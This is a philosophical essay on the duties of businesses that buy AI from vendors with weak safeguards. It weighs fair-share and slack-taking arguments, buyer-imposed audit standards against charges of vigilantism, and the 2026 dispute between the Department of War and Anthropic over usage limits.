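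Endörfer and Larue pose a dilemma for Heath. Suppose that a factory dumps waste into a river, and its customers live downstream. The customers might prefer a slightly dirty river and cheaper goods to a clean river and more expensive goods, so the efficient amount of waste may not be zero. To find that amount, the factory would have to know how much pollution each customer would accept at each price. A perfectly competitive market would reveal this information, but the factory doesn't operate in one. So if Heath wants firms to reach the efficient outcome, he requires them to have information they can't get.

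He could require less by falling back on his "bottom-up" defence of the market, under which each exchange need only benefit the people who make it. Endörfer and Larue reply that this requirement is too weak, because such an exchange can still injure a third party, as the insurer's contract with A may.

Endörfer and Larue also doubt that ethical rules can make up for failed regulation. If A knows its safeguards are poor and doesn't care, an ethical rule won't change what it does. If nobody knows how dangerous A's model is, good intentions won't be enough to find out. Ethical rules could still guide people who would behave well if somebody told them the rule, but they think this group is too small to save Heath's theory.

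This objection seems to me weaker when buyers are included.

A may not care about its safeguards, but the insurer can respond by signing with B. The insurer only has to judge whether A's extra danger outweighs $100,000, not work out the ideal amount of AI safety, and a rough answer is enough if A is careless enough. This comparison goes beyond Pareto efficiency, which was also Moriarty's complaint about Heath's own duties, but that won't trouble a buyer who is willing to weigh losses against gains.

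Endörfer and Larue discuss a further reply from Heath in a footnote. Where firms won't comply with the best set of rules, he would move to the next best, and so on. They object that he doesn't explain which problems justify moving to a lower set, and that doing so enough times would lead back to business as usual. The objection is fair, and an executive could abuse the idea by treating each gap in the law as a reason to move down again. But Heath gives firms duties beyond the law because the law has gaps, so a gap can't by itself be a reason to relax those duties.

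Endörfer and Larue would repair the theory by dropping its aim of efficiency. In their version, firms and others in markets should make exchanges that they expect to benefit both sides, without discriminating against anyone or exploiting market failures that foreseeably place severe burdens on third parties. Workers might reasonably accept some harmless air pollution from a steel mill that gives them good jobs, but not a wage too low to live on. The duty covers people who contribute to a burden indirectly, if they know or should know that they do, which could include A's customers.

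The repair would change some of the insurer's choices. Suppose A's weak safeguards let spammers annoy five million people, at a cost of five cents each, or $250,000 in total. Or suppose they create a one in 1,200 chance of an attack that costs a hospital $300m, which is an expected cost of $250,000. On the cost calculation, the insurer has equal reason to avoid A in both cases. Endörfer and Larue care about what each person has to bear, so they could tolerate the spam and object to the attack. But they leave open whether people's consent matters before anyone knows who will suffer or only afterwards, which makes a great difference when the attack is so unlikely.

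### What replaces the permission?

Even if the critics are right that the insurer may no longer choose on price and quality alone, it may still be allowed to choose A. It would have to consider the danger to outsiders, which the permission had let it ignore. It might then find that A and B hardly differ, or that B has a worse problem of its own, and sign with A. In that case the purchase would be acceptable, but the executive's argument would still be unsound.

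We also can't tell from the regulator's failure how much the insurer must do. If the night nurse doesn't turn up, the day nurse can't simply go home. She might have to stay until morning, stay for an hour or telephone the ward manager. Which of these she must do depends on the patients, the hospital and her own obligations.

Philosophers have proposed different replacements. Hassoun says that buyers must stay within the moral constraints, and that they may, and sometimes must, also use their purchases to bring about good changes. Rawls would have the insurer's managers help to create the missing institutions. *Unethical Consumption and Obligations to Signal* (2015), which is about unjust labour practices, proposes that individuals signal their commitment to ethical consumption as a first step towards acting together. Others may not believe a signal that is too easy to send, so the essay recommends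 deliberately buying only ethically produced goods, which costs enough to be credible. For the insurer, paying $100,000 a year more for B would be a more credible signal than a press release about responsible AI.

These proposals can conflict. If the insurer buys B and tells nobody, it avoids adding to the harm but sends no signal. If it buys A and gives the $100,000 it saves to a campaign for a good AI law, it works toward the missing institutions but continues to fund a careless vendor. The claim that the buyer's freedom has lapsed does not by itself explain what is wrong with either choice.

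### All or nothing, or by degrees?

Hassoun writes of what people may do "under just institutions" and "absent just institutions", which suggests that a buyer either has the freedom or doesn't. If institutions had to be perfect, nobody would be free to choose even chicken by its price, but if it were enough that some law existed, buyers would keep the freedom through almost any regulatory failure. Hussain's "reasonably well managed" markets fall between these extremes, but any single threshold would make a small change in enforcement matter a great deal to buyers near it.

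It would be better to apply the condition to each kind of harm separately, because a country that inspects chicken well may still inspect AI badly. Hassoun's constraints concern particular wrongs, so it would fit her account to say that a failure in one area leaves the buyer's freedom intact in others. For example, weak AI law would not by itself stop the insurer from choosing office chairs by price.

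Another is to let the freedom shrink by degrees within an area. Let *D* be the extra harm to outsiders from choosing A when there is no regulation, and let *c* be the extra price of B. Suppose that regulators prevent a share *r* of the harm from both vendors and that prices stay the same. The extra harm from A is then (1 − *r*) × *D*, and the insurer should choose B if this is more than *c*. In other words, it should choose B if:

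*r* < 1 − *c*/*D*

If *D* is $250,000 and *c* is $100,000, the insurer may choose A once regulators prevent 60% of the harm. The table compares this with an all-or-nothing rule whose threshold is 50%.

| Share of harm prevented | Extra harm from A that remains | By degrees | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $250,000 | Choose B | Price alone is not enough |
| 30% | $175,000 | Choose B | Price alone is not enough |
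| 50% | $125,000 | Choose B | Price alone is enough |
| 70% | $75,000 | May choose A | Price alone is enough |
| 90% | $25,000 | May choose A | Price alone is enough |

The two rules differ when regulators prevent 50% of the harm, where the all-or-nothing rule lets the insurer save $100,000 by exposing outsiders to $125,000 of harm. The graded rule also sets a cut-off for each purchase, but the cut-off depends on the amounts at stake. If B cost only $20,000 more than A, regulators would have to prevent 92% of the harm before the insurer could ignore the difference.

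How the regulation works also matters. Suppose regulators don't prevent any harm but make each vendor pay for a share of the harm it causes, and vendors pass the charge on to buyers. In the original example, A adds $300,000 of harm and B adds $50,000. If the share is more than 40%, A becomes more expensive than B, and an insurer that looks only at price and quality will choose B. Buyers can therefore regain their freedom in practice well before the law is complete.

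The graded rule is harder to reconcile with the views of people who think in terms of rights. If A's remaining danger includes a small chance that somebody dies, they may object to offsetting that chance with the insurer's savings. But delivering office chairs by lorry also carries a small chance of killing somebody, so anyone who lets the insurer buy chairs must accept that some risks are small enough to take. A theory of rights must therefore also consider degrees of risk, though it may give much more weight to severe harms.

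The best argument for a fixed line is that without one, the insurer would be judging its own case. Nobody can measure *r* for frontier AI, and executives who want the cheaper product will be tempted to estimate it in their own favor. A simple test is harder to bend. Under that test, the insurer may not treat "it's legal" as an answer if no binding rule covers the harm or nobody independent checks whether vendors obey it. The test would determine when the insurer has to look into the danger. Which product it may buy could then depend on how much difference it finds between A and B.

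## How much does one buyer owe when others do nothing?

Where nobody independent checks AI vendors, buyers could pay for the checks themselves. Suppose a hundred companies, including the insurer, use the same few vendors, and the vendors agree to let outside auditors examine their safeguards. The audits would cost $5m a year, or $50,000 per company if split equally, and prevent $20m of expected harm to outsiders. The auditors need a full team to start, so they can do nothing with less than $5m. But forty companies refuse to pay because the audits would mostly protect other people.

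The remaining sixty companies can each pay $50,000, which raises $3m, too little to buy any audits. They can instead each pay about $83,000 and get the audits, or they can keep their money. The choice gets harder as more companies drop out.

| Companies willing to pay | Raised at $50,000 each | Cost to each of raising $5m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5.0m | $50,000 |
| 60 | $3.0m | about $83,000 |
| 30 | $1.5m | about $167,000 |
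| 10 | $0.5m | $500,000 |

Under a fairer scheme, large companies might owe more than small ones, but the same problem would arise once some of them refused.

### Fair shares

Murphy (2000) argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* that the duty to benefit others belongs to all of us together. Each person owes the fair share she would have to contribute if everyone else did their part. On this view, the insurer owes $50,000 whether forty or ninety companies refuse.

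DiGiovanni (2012) explains in *Against Collective Consequentialism* that Murphy objects to a duty to do as much good as possible because, when some people don't comply, the duty becomes heavier for those who do. Critics of utilitarianism usually complain that it is too demanding, but Murphy doesn't see this as the fault, because any familiar morality can be very demanding for someone unlucky. For example, a parent with a chronically ill child and no health insurance may have to take whatever job pays most.

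Murphy's limit applies to how much a person gives up, and within it she should still do the most good she can, a combination he had proposed earlier in *The demands of beneficence* (1993). So he would have the insurer spend its $50,000 where it would achieve something, such as on backup systems for a hospital, rather than pay it into a fund that will stop at $3m.

In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a harder case for Murphy's view, from the philosopher Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and any one of the ten adults on the shore could save them all. Nine of the adults leave. On Murphy's view, the tenth has to save only one child and may then leave.

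One could avoid this result by dividing the work again each time somebody leaves, so that if five adults remained, each would owe two rescues. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say Murphy would reject this, so he has to choose when to count the adults. They think any choice would be arbitrary if people arrived at the pond twenty seconds apart. It is equally unclear whether the duty to fund the audits fell on the hundred companies invited or the sixty that accepted. A fixed share can also be too large. If the auditors found a way to do the work for $3m, each company would still owe the $50,000 worked out beforehand, although $30,000 each would be enough.

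### Taking up the slack

Murphy wants to protect people who do their share from having to make up for people who don't. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) objects that those in need should not have to suffer for these failures either. They also stand to lose much more. Making up the shortfall would cost the sixty companies an extra $2m between them, while leaving it would expose outsiders to $20m of harm.

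Several philosophers therefore think that people must sometimes do more than their fair share. Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* (2021), cites Elizabeth Ashford for the view that justice may require this when lives are at stake. Stemplowska, writing about refugees in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, defends the stronger view that others may under some conditions force people to do what non-compliers have left undone. Coercion matters less for the audits, because an authority that could make sixty willing companies pay $83,000 each could presumably make all hundred pay $50,000 each.

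It still seems unfair that the sixty should have to make up for the forty. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees, but blames the shirkers rather than the principle that requires others to step in. Shirkers wrong both the people they fail to help and the people who have to do more as a result. Finley's real-world example is Italy's search for migrants in the Mediterranean, which reportedly saved some 200,000 people in a year. The Italian government then appealed to the rest of the EU because it thought it unfair to bear the cost alone.

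A company can wrong the others by refusing to join the audit fund, because the audits cost the same in total without it and the others have to pay its share. If a sixty-first company joined, each would pay about $82,000 instead of $83,000. The original sixty would save about $82,000 between them, the same amount the newcomer would pay.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that a duty to take up slack would encourage this behaviour, since people are more tempted to hold back when they know that others will cover for them. Finley replies that holding back would still be wrong, but does not claim to settle whether the duty would encourage it. The worry is serious for companies, because their finance directors look for costs that somebody else will cover. A conditional pledge would remove part of the problem. Each company could promise up to $83,000, payable only if the promises reached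 $5m in total. No company could then lose money on a fund that fell short, though some could still benefit from a successful one without paying.

Even if the sixty must take up some slack, it doesn't follow that they must always take up all of it. Someone who only adds up costs and benefits would tell a single company to spend $5m to prevent $20m of harm. Finley leaves the amount open, and allows that a duty to rescue may end where the cost becomes too great. If only ten companies were willing, the insurer would have to pay $500,000, which is everything it gains from vendor A. That is much harder to require than the extra $33,000 it would pay with sixty willing.

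### Why justice may ask for less

Valentini disagrees with Ashford about what justice requires. She starts from Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions and help create missing ones, and argues that the more widely people neglect this duty, the less it demands of everyone else.

Her argument depends on a distinction between justice, the duty to give others what we owe them, and beneficence, the duty to help others with what is ours. Suppose Carl, who is disabled, has paid Jenny's company to deliver his meals. Jenny owes Carl his food, so he can demand it, and the state may make her deliver it. Now suppose instead that Jenny meets a malnourished Carl while travelling abroad, and that she is entitled to everything she has. She would act wrongly if she ignored him, but she does not owe him her food, so he cannot demand it as his own and should be grateful if she shares it.

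Valentini then imagines a fairly good university whose contracts don't let lecturers cover for absent colleagues, so students miss some classes and get their marks late. Seventy percent of the staff campaign for better contracts and 30% do nothing. The 70% could succeed on their own with some extra effort. Valentini thinks it would be good if they made that effort, but that the students have no right to it. The students can complain about the university and about the 30%, but the 70% have already done what they owed the students.

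It would be different at a university where everyone understood that colleagues cover for one another, because the extra work would then be part of the job. Similarly, Valentini says that citizens owe it to one another to cover for those who don't do their share only where their society understands citizenship that way, and she suspects that Britain does not.

Ashford's supporters could answer that late marks are trivial and severe poverty is not. Valentini replies that higher stakes make a duty weightier but do not show that anyone has a right to have it performed. In her view, the citizens who have done their share may still have a weighty duty to do more, but it is a duty of beneficence, and they can fulfil it by working for reform if that is clearly the best way to help.

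In Valentini's next case, 70% of the population does nothing. John, a shopkeeper, is willing to do his share for a fairer society, even though he would have to postpone refurbishing his shop. The reforms need wide support to succeed, and he can be virtually certain that they won't get it. Valentini thinks it would be wasteful and unfair to insist that he spend the money anyway, so he has no duty of justice to contribute. It follows that people may owe the least as a matter of justice where neglect has made things worst.

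Valentini reaches a starker result in a case where there is no institution to blame. She imagines a couple trapped in a cave by a boulder. The tourists picnicking outside could move it together but not alone, and each knows that the others won't help. By the time a rescue team arrives, the couple have brain damage. Valentini concludes that the tourists are bad people but that none of them broke a duty to push, since pushing alone would have been useless.

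If we extend her argument to the audits, justice requires at most $50,000 from each of the sixty companies. It requires nothing if they can foresee that none of them will pay more and that the fund will stop at $3m. Beneficence may still require them to pay $83,000 each, since together they can make the audits happen, but the people the audits would protect could not demand the extra money.

This excuses a reluctant company less often than it may seem. The company must be able to foresee with a high degree of certainty that its contribution would be futile, and if it is merely unsure what the others will do, it still has its duty. Since successful audits would prevent $20m of harm, a payment of $50,000 is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 400 chance of deciding whether they go ahead. People should also signal that they are willing to do their share, except where signalling is plainly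 pointless, and the conditional pledge would be an inexpensive way to do so. Otherwise a hundred companies could each stay silent, take the others' silence as proof that nobody is willing, and conclude that none of them owes anything.

Valentini adds that someone who avoids a cost in this way can afford to help more elsewhere. If John keeps the money he would have spent on reform, he should give more to charity than he otherwise would. By the same reasoning, an insurer excused from paying its $50,000 because the fund has collapsed should not simply keep the money as profit.

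Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, takes a stricter view of what injustice requires of individuals. He argues that where there is injustice, we have collective obligations that would end it if everyone met them, and that collective obligations can only consist of individual ones. A well-off person therefore can't use the small effect of her contribution as a reason to refuse. This is a good answer to a company that says $50,000 is nothing beside $5m, but a weaker one to a company that says the fund will fail. Valentini agrees that full compliance would bring about justice, but she denies that this shows what a person owes when compliance is far from full.

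### Helping and harming

Valentini writes about distributive justice, with poverty as her main example, but her argument would probably also apply to building an AI regulator. A campaign for a new agency needs many supporters, just as a campaign for fairer taxes does, and who can demand extra effort from those who have already done their part doesn't depend on what the agency is for.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska contrast Murphy's collective duty of beneficence with the duty not to harm, which each of us has individually. If ten factories poison a river, the owner of the tenth can't claim a right to a fair share of the poisoning. An owner who stops is ending their own contribution, not taking up the others' slack, and would have had to stop even if the other nine factories had never opened.

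Other people's wrongdoing can even make this duty harder to obey. DiGiovanni reports an example of Murphy's in which a murderous regime orders a man to cooperate, and ordinary morality may leave him no choice but to flee or die. He would have to sacrifice very little if the officials around him were doing their duty, but their failure to do it doesn't reduce his.

The insurer should therefore treat paying for audits and choosing between A and B as separate decisions. Paying for audits would help prevent harm that the insurer may have done nothing to cause, so Murphy's limit and Valentini's argument are both relevant. When it chooses between A and B, it is deciding what its own money will support. If a contract with A adds $250,000 more expected harm than one with B, it does so even when every rival has also signed with A. The insurer would therefore pay the extra $100,000 for B to avoid adding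 that harm itself, not to make up for what its rivals failed to do.

But Valentini's point about futility could apply again if the contract made no difference. The tenth factory may do no further damage if the river is already dead, and A may spend the same on safeguards whether or not the insurer is a customer. Whether a single purchase has any effect is a factual question. Valentini also thinks people partly responsible for an injustice may have to act against it even when they can't expect results, if this is the most credible way to express regret. That could apply to a company that has paid A for several years and ignored the reports about it.

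### "Our competitors do it too"

A company may accept all this and still say that it can't afford to behave better than its rivals. Heath discusses this argument in a 2018 article, *"But Everyone Else Is Doing It"*. As Blunden reports, Heath accepts that a firm may quickly go out of business if it stops exploiting market failures while its competitors continue. He thinks this gives the firm at best an excuse, not a justification.

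Someone who breaks a window to reach a choking child is justified, because breaking it was the right thing to do. A driver who speeds through a red light because a hijacker is pointing a gun at her has an excuse. Running the light was dangerous and she had reason not to do it, but we don't blame her. If competition only excuses buying A, the firm still has a duty to avoid A and should act on it as soon as the pressure eases.

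Heath also allows this excuse only to firms that are trying to bring others into line, for instance by supporting regulation that would correct the market failure. Abraham Singer, who disagrees with Heath about equality, accepts the same condition.

The insurer would have trouble claiming the excuse. If it collects $200m a year in premiums, the extra $100,000 for B is 0.05% of that, or 25 cents on a $500 policy. Customers won't leave over 25 cents, so its rivals' choice of A doesn't threaten the business.

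A small company that processes claims for insurers might have a better case for staying with A. Suppose AI is its largest expense, it makes a profit of $60,000 a year, and all its competitors use A. If it switched to B and could not raise its prices, it would lose $40,000 a year. Heath would excuse it for not switching, provided it worked to change the situation. On legislation, his list of ten duties requires only that a company not oppose a law, but this company would have to do more. It would have to tell legislators that it supports a rule making A improve its safeguards, and object if its trade association lobbied against one. It could also offer its clients a version that runs on B at a higher price, in case some of them are willing to pay.

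This is not much to ask, because a rule that raised the price of A would also raise every competitor's costs, so the company could pass on much of the increase without losing its clients. If it campaigned against such a rule, it would help maintain the pressure it gives as its excuse.

However, a company could easily abuse this condition by writing one letter in favour of a bill it expects to fail, then continuing to buy from A for years. Blunden's summary doesn't say how much effort Heath requires. Reasonable tests would be whether the company still supports the bill when it looks likely to pass, and whether it spends anything close to what it saves by buying the cheaper product on that support.

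### Can campaigning replace buying the safer product?

Even on Valentini's account, campaigning for a law may not entitle the insurer to buy A. She says that if taxes on the well-off are too low, justice requires them to support higher taxes but not to hand over money on their own. Part of her reason, like Rawls's, is that individuals can't foresee their effect on a whole society's distribution. A haulage company doesn't need that kind of foresight to see that it should repair its lorries' brakes, and it may not postpone the repairs because it is campaigning for compulsory inspections. If a contract with A adds to the danger in a similar way, the insurer may not campaign for a law instead of changing vendor.

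Somebody who cares only about the total amount of harm could object that donating to the campaign does more good. If a $100,000 donation added one in a thousand to the chance of a law that prevents $500m of harm, it would be worth $500,000 to outsiders on average, twice as much as choosing B. But the insurer could buy B, donate the $100,000 and still be $300,000 better off than without the technology. The comparison therefore gives it a good reason to donate but no reason to sign with A, unless it has already decided to give up only $100,000. Who bears the risk also matters, because people whom A's other customers attack this year get nothing from a law that protects somebody else in 2030.

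A buyer can take political action instead of changing its purchase in two situations. The first is the small claims processor's, since it can't afford B until the rules change. The second is the insurer's, if its contract adds no harm whichever vendor it chooses. The insurer could then do more for outsiders by supporting a law than by paying extra for B, and its contract would cause no harm to weigh against that benefit.

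Buyers who act on safety themselves can also make a law less likely. Stanford GSB (2019) describes research on companies that exceed regulations to weaken public and political support for stricter ones. An insurer that switches to B could have a similar effect without intending to. If sixty companies publicise their audit fund, a legislator may decide that the industry has solved the problem, even though the other forty pay nothing and the sixty could stop next year. Buyers who also want a law should say so when they announce the fund.

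## May buyers impose safety standards that no legislature has adopted?

The companies in the audit fund paid to examine vendors that had agreed to be audited. Suppose forty other large firms, mostly banks and insurers, announce that from next year they will buy AI only from vendors that hire outside auditors and publish the results. These firms provide $600m of vendor A's $2bn revenue, and an audit would cost A $5m a year, so A will almost certainly comply.

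California's law on frontier AI does not require audits. The forty firms would be imposing a stricter rule, backed by a penalty far larger than the state's fines, and voters cannot remove them. This may be the most serious objection to asking more of buyers. When people use their purchases to change how others behave, they make a kind of private law, and those with the most money have the most influence over it.

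### Hussain's charge of vigilantism

Waheed Hussain developed the objection in "Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?" (2012). A vigilante may catch a real thief, but he takes over work that belongs to the police and courts. Hussain thinks that buyers who try to reform an industry can do something similar, even in a good cause. He compares them with a rich man who bribes politicians to spend more on health care for the poor. The bribe may produce a better policy, but nobody should make policy that way.

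This argument applies to the forty firms because they want A to change, but not to an insurer that picks B only to avoid taking part in A's carelessness. Anyone who likes the firms' cause should consider how others could use the same method. Stanford CDDRL's talk announcement, *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?*, asks whether, if people may press companies to treat animals better, they may also press pharmacies not to stock the morning-after pill.

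Hussain names five values that such campaigns can damage. Customers can in practice take away basic liberties that the law protects, for instance by organising against shopkeepers of a minority religion. They can also damage political equality, since a rich group can apply pressure that a poor one can't. *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?* ("Is ethical consumption a threat to liberal democracy?", Matsuo 2023) recounts Hussain's example of American Jews who boycotted Mexico as a holiday destination after its government voted for a 1975 United Nations resolution that treated Zionism as a form of racism. Palestinians had too little money to put similar pressure on another country.

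Campaigners can also bypass democratic deliberation, in which citizens try to persuade one another before anyone acts. Hussain's fourth value is justified coercion. The state enforces the property rights that give customers their market power, so he thinks people who use this power to change society owe everyone a public justification. Finally, he wants to limit political conflict, because people who disagree about nearly everything still need to trade with one another.

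He concludes that buyers may campaign for social change only on six conditions:

1. They do not deprive anyone of basic liberties.
2. They aim at significant progress on an agenda that rests on a reasonable view of the common good.
3. The formal democratic process has not already addressed the issue.
4. A suitably representative and deliberative process guides the campaign.
5. That process produces standards and arguments that could be the basis of later legislation.
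6. The whole effort aims to raise awareness and, if necessary, to put the issue before a legislature.

A campaign that meets these conditions is an informal first stage of lawmaking. Hussain doesn't require campaigns to meet them where injustice is extreme, as under apartheid, but he doesn't think most wealthy democracies are that unjust.

Hussain exempts people who buy on price and quality from all six, because he thinks the market's benefits depend on such buying. He admits that it also changes society enormously, and credits it with "new cities and towns". He thinks ethical preferences tend to conflict with the preferences of other consumers, workers and investors, so acting on them creates few such benefits.

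### The audit group under the six conditions

The forty firms easily satisfy the condition about liberties, unless they also demand, say, that A dismiss an engineer who speaks against audits. Protecting hospitals from attack is plainly part of a reasonable view of the common good, but a group that can demand audits could also demand a discount for its members, which is not part of such a view. Fink and Schubert point out that buyers who act together can form a cartel, which forces prices down until suppliers produce less or produce something worse. The forty should therefore keep prices out of their agreement, and even then they would need advice on competition law.

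To give legislators something they could use, the group would have to publish its audit standard and the reasons for it. A secret list of approved vendors would not be enough. The group would also have to want legislators to take up the issue. Firms that hoped their own scheme would keep the government away would fail the last condition.

The condition about representation is much harder to meet. The forty purchasing departments represent only their own companies. They don't represent the hospitals, or A's smaller customers, who may have to pay part of the $5m. They also don't represent a new vendor with $20m of revenue, which would have to spend a quarter of it on an audit at the same price.

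The group could give these people seats on a board, but it would have to decide whether AI vendors should have seats too. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, includes logging companies in its governance. Hassoun cites critics who say that companies have consequently won certificates while cutting down ancient forests, and she infers that a more inclusive process can produce worse results. Albertsen (2022), in *Democratic Ethical Consumption and Social Justice*, replies that the logging companies seemed to represent only their own interests, and that corporations are themselves usually undemocratic. He is defending the condition about representation, but his reply applies equally to banks, which is a problem for the forty firms. The firms could let vendors give evidence without a vote, and they should not keep all the votes for themselves.

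Hussain adds a rule for campaigns that cross borders. British shoppers may refuse goods from a Philippine factory because it breaks Philippine or international labour standards, but not because it falls short of British ones. By analogy, the rule would bar an insurer in Munich from demanding more of a Californian vendor than California or an international agreement does. The analogy is weak, however, because the factory's conditions affect people in the Philippines, who can change their own laws, whereas a criminal could use the Californian model against a hospital in Munich, whose patients have no vote in California.

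### Has a legislature that refuses to act settled the matter?

The condition that the democratic process has not already addressed the issue could stop the forty firms entirely. Utah's legislature considered a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans but did not pass it. Perhaps this means the legislature has decided the issue and buyers in Utah must accept its decision.

But Utah declined only to require developers to publish safety plans. When lawmakers let vendors operate without a safety plan or an audit, they ordinarily also leave customers free to reject those vendors, just as diners may avoid smoky restaurants where smoking is legal. Lawmakers could remove that freedom by forbidding firms to reject suppliers on such grounds, and buyers could then no longer impose these standards.

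MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they call market vigilantism. As Matsuo explains their argument, pressing a company to break the law would be an attack on a democratic decision, but asking it to exceed the legal minimum is not. This is convincing where the law only sets a minimum, but less so where lawmakers have struck a balance that buyers upset. Suppose a legislature requires audits but exempts vendors with less than $50m of revenue so that newcomers can compete with larger vendors. If the forty firms refuse every unaudited newcomer, they defeat the purpose of the exemption. They break no law, but they should have a better reason than disagreeing with the legislators, such as evidence the legislators had not seen.

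Taken literally, the condition also has a strange result in Illinois, which has adopted audits but will not require them until 2028. If Illinois has therefore addressed the issue, buyers there may not insist on audits in 2027. Buyers could impose a standard only if the legislature had never considered it, and not if the legislature had rejected or approved it. Yet a legislature's approval is some of the best evidence a buyer can have that a standard is acceptable to the public. It is also unclear which legislature counts when a vendor sells the same model in Utah, Illinois and Germany.

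MacDonald and Barry doubt that there is a clear moment when a legislature has finished with a complicated issue. Hassoun gives the example of American forests, where the Bush administration loosened the rules of an existing plan to make logging easier and companies went on challenging the plan. Colorado likewise replaced its 2024 AI Act after two years. A law may also address a problem without ending it, as in Matsuo's example of discrimination against women, which continues inside organisations long after legislatures have acted. A boycott over such discrimination could never meet Hussain's condition.

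It also matters how a legislature came to refuse a standard. Congress has neither passed nor rejected the FRONTIER Act, since it has held no final vote on it. When a few companies have dominated a debate through lobbying and donations, MacDonald and Barry think a boycott of those companies can make politics more equal. The forty firms could use this argument only if they had not been lobbying against the bill themselves.

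Albertsen gives up this condition as Hussain wrote it, along with the two about preparing legislation. He suggests a weaker priority, under which people should prefer democratic decisions to private campaigns when the decisions would be at least as effective, or when nobody knows which would be more effective. So if Illinois's audits work as well as the group's, the forty should adopt the state's standard in 2028 and drop their own. Until a law is in force, they have no democratic decision to defer to. They may not know whether a future federal law would work better than private audits, but they can demand audits now and also support the law.

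### How far the other replies succeed

MacDonald and Barry also object that Hussain idealises politics. He worries about unequal power in markets, but they argue that companies hold the most organised and concentrated power, and that shoppers often band together to resist it. We therefore can't assume that citizens have equal influence until a boycott disturbs it. This defends shoppers well, but the forty firms are themselves large companies. They may usefully limit A's power, but that doesn't mean they speak for the hospital.

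The comparison with bribery fails too, because an official who takes a bribe sells a decision he has a duty to make on its merits, while a customer who asks for an audit corrupts nobody. But Hussain doesn't need the comparison, since his complaint about unequal influence doesn't depend on corruption.

His demand that campaigns prepare the way for legislation is also too narrow. Matsuo describes people who object to a company's sexist advertising but would oppose a ban because it could restrict free speech. It is hard to see why they should have to ask for a law they don't want before they may stop buying the product. This objection matters less for AI audits, since most people who want audits would welcome a law requiring them.

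Fink and Schubert object to Hussain's exemption for ordinary buying. Hussain holds that practices that change society significantly need democratic limits, but that practices essential to the market's benefits do not. Ordinary buying fits both descriptions, so his premises contradict each other when applied to it. The many firms that choose A because it is cheap also change the industry without a vote.

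As Fink and Schubert complain, basing the exemption on motive also lets buyers improve their moral standing by becoming selfish. Suppose the forty firms keep their audit rule but announce that they want audits only to protect their own data. Vendors would feel exactly the same pressure, but the firms would no longer have to meet any of the six conditions, because they had stopped caring about hospitals.

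Hussain could remove the contradiction by treating the market's benefits as grounds for an exception to a general rule. The exception would depend on a purchase's effects, not the buyer's motives. An audit rule whose safety benefits outweighed its cost might qualify, while a cheap contract that endangered strangers might not. So Fink and Schubert refute the claim that buying on price and quality has a special status, but not the premise that people who use market power to change society owe something to those affected. The six conditions could even be applied to everybody, though Hussain thinks this would end ordinary shopping.

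Fink and Schubert prefer the view that the state is first responsible for protecting people from the effects of economic change, and that the democratic requirements pass to buyers only where the state fails. If a small vendor closes because it can't afford an audit, its staff can live on unemployment insurance in a good welfare state. Where there is no such insurance, the forty firms would have to consider what happens to those workers. On this view, weak institutions can give buyers more reason to use their power and also make them more answerable for how they use it.

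Hassoun challenges the priority that Hussain gives to procedure. She accepts that rich buyers may not override a reasonable democratic decision about whether children should stay at school until 16 or 18, but not that a democratic decision could excuse putting a five-year-old to work in a mine. Most questions about AI audits are more like the school-leaving age, since informed people disagree about what auditors should test and how often. A developer's duty to tell a hospital that the developer's agents have broken into its computers is closer to the case of the child in the mine.

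She also answers Hussain on coercion, arguing that the state must justify its property laws but shoppers need not justify each purchase they make under them. On conflict, she replies that boycotts mostly reflect political disagreements people already have. Her parents support the Tea Party and she supports the Greens, but they have all boycotted Walmart.

However, Hassoun permits only campaigns that actually do good, whatever the campaigners believe, and the forty firms can't be sure of that in advance. If audits became a formality that drove careful small vendors out of business, the firms would have acted wrongly, though in good faith. Albertsen objects that Hassoun's examples assume we already know that democratic deliberation has failed and that something else would have worked. When buyers don't know this, wide consultation may reveal a mistake before they impose it on an industry. Good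 results can therefore outweigh democratic procedure, but representation still matters as a precaution against error and self-interest, even if it is no longer a strict condition.

Matsuo's own proposal, "restrained vigilantism", keeps many of the remaining conditions. Buyers may press for more than the law requires and need not seek legislation, but they must respect basic liberties, pursue the common good, say whose interests they represent and be alert to differences in power. They must also publish accurate evidence, do no more damage than the wrong justifies, and refrain from acting if they can't find reliable grounds. The forty firms would have to tell A exactly which audit would satisfy them, give it time to arrange one, and take reasonable care to spare employees who had no say over A's safeguards.

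### A buyer who wants the law alone to set limits

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, took nearly the opposite position from the forty firms. It wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. The department had used the models since 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance within the United States or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It had put these limits into its contracts and built them into the models, as Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports.

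There is a good democratic argument for the Department of War's position, because voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. Anthropic's chief executive partly agrees. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that the department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors.

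But Amodei argues that some surveillance is lawful only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life. One could object that Congress knows about the practice and has not banned it. But allowing the government to do something does not require companies to help, so the vendor remains free to refuse the department's request.

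A requirement to allow any lawful use is also a standard for vendors, and the department was using its purchasing power to impose it. If it had merely signed with another vendor, it would have done no more than the insurer does in choosing B. But according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the president and the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The government was therefore restricting what others could buy, whereas the forty firms decide only what they themselves will buy.

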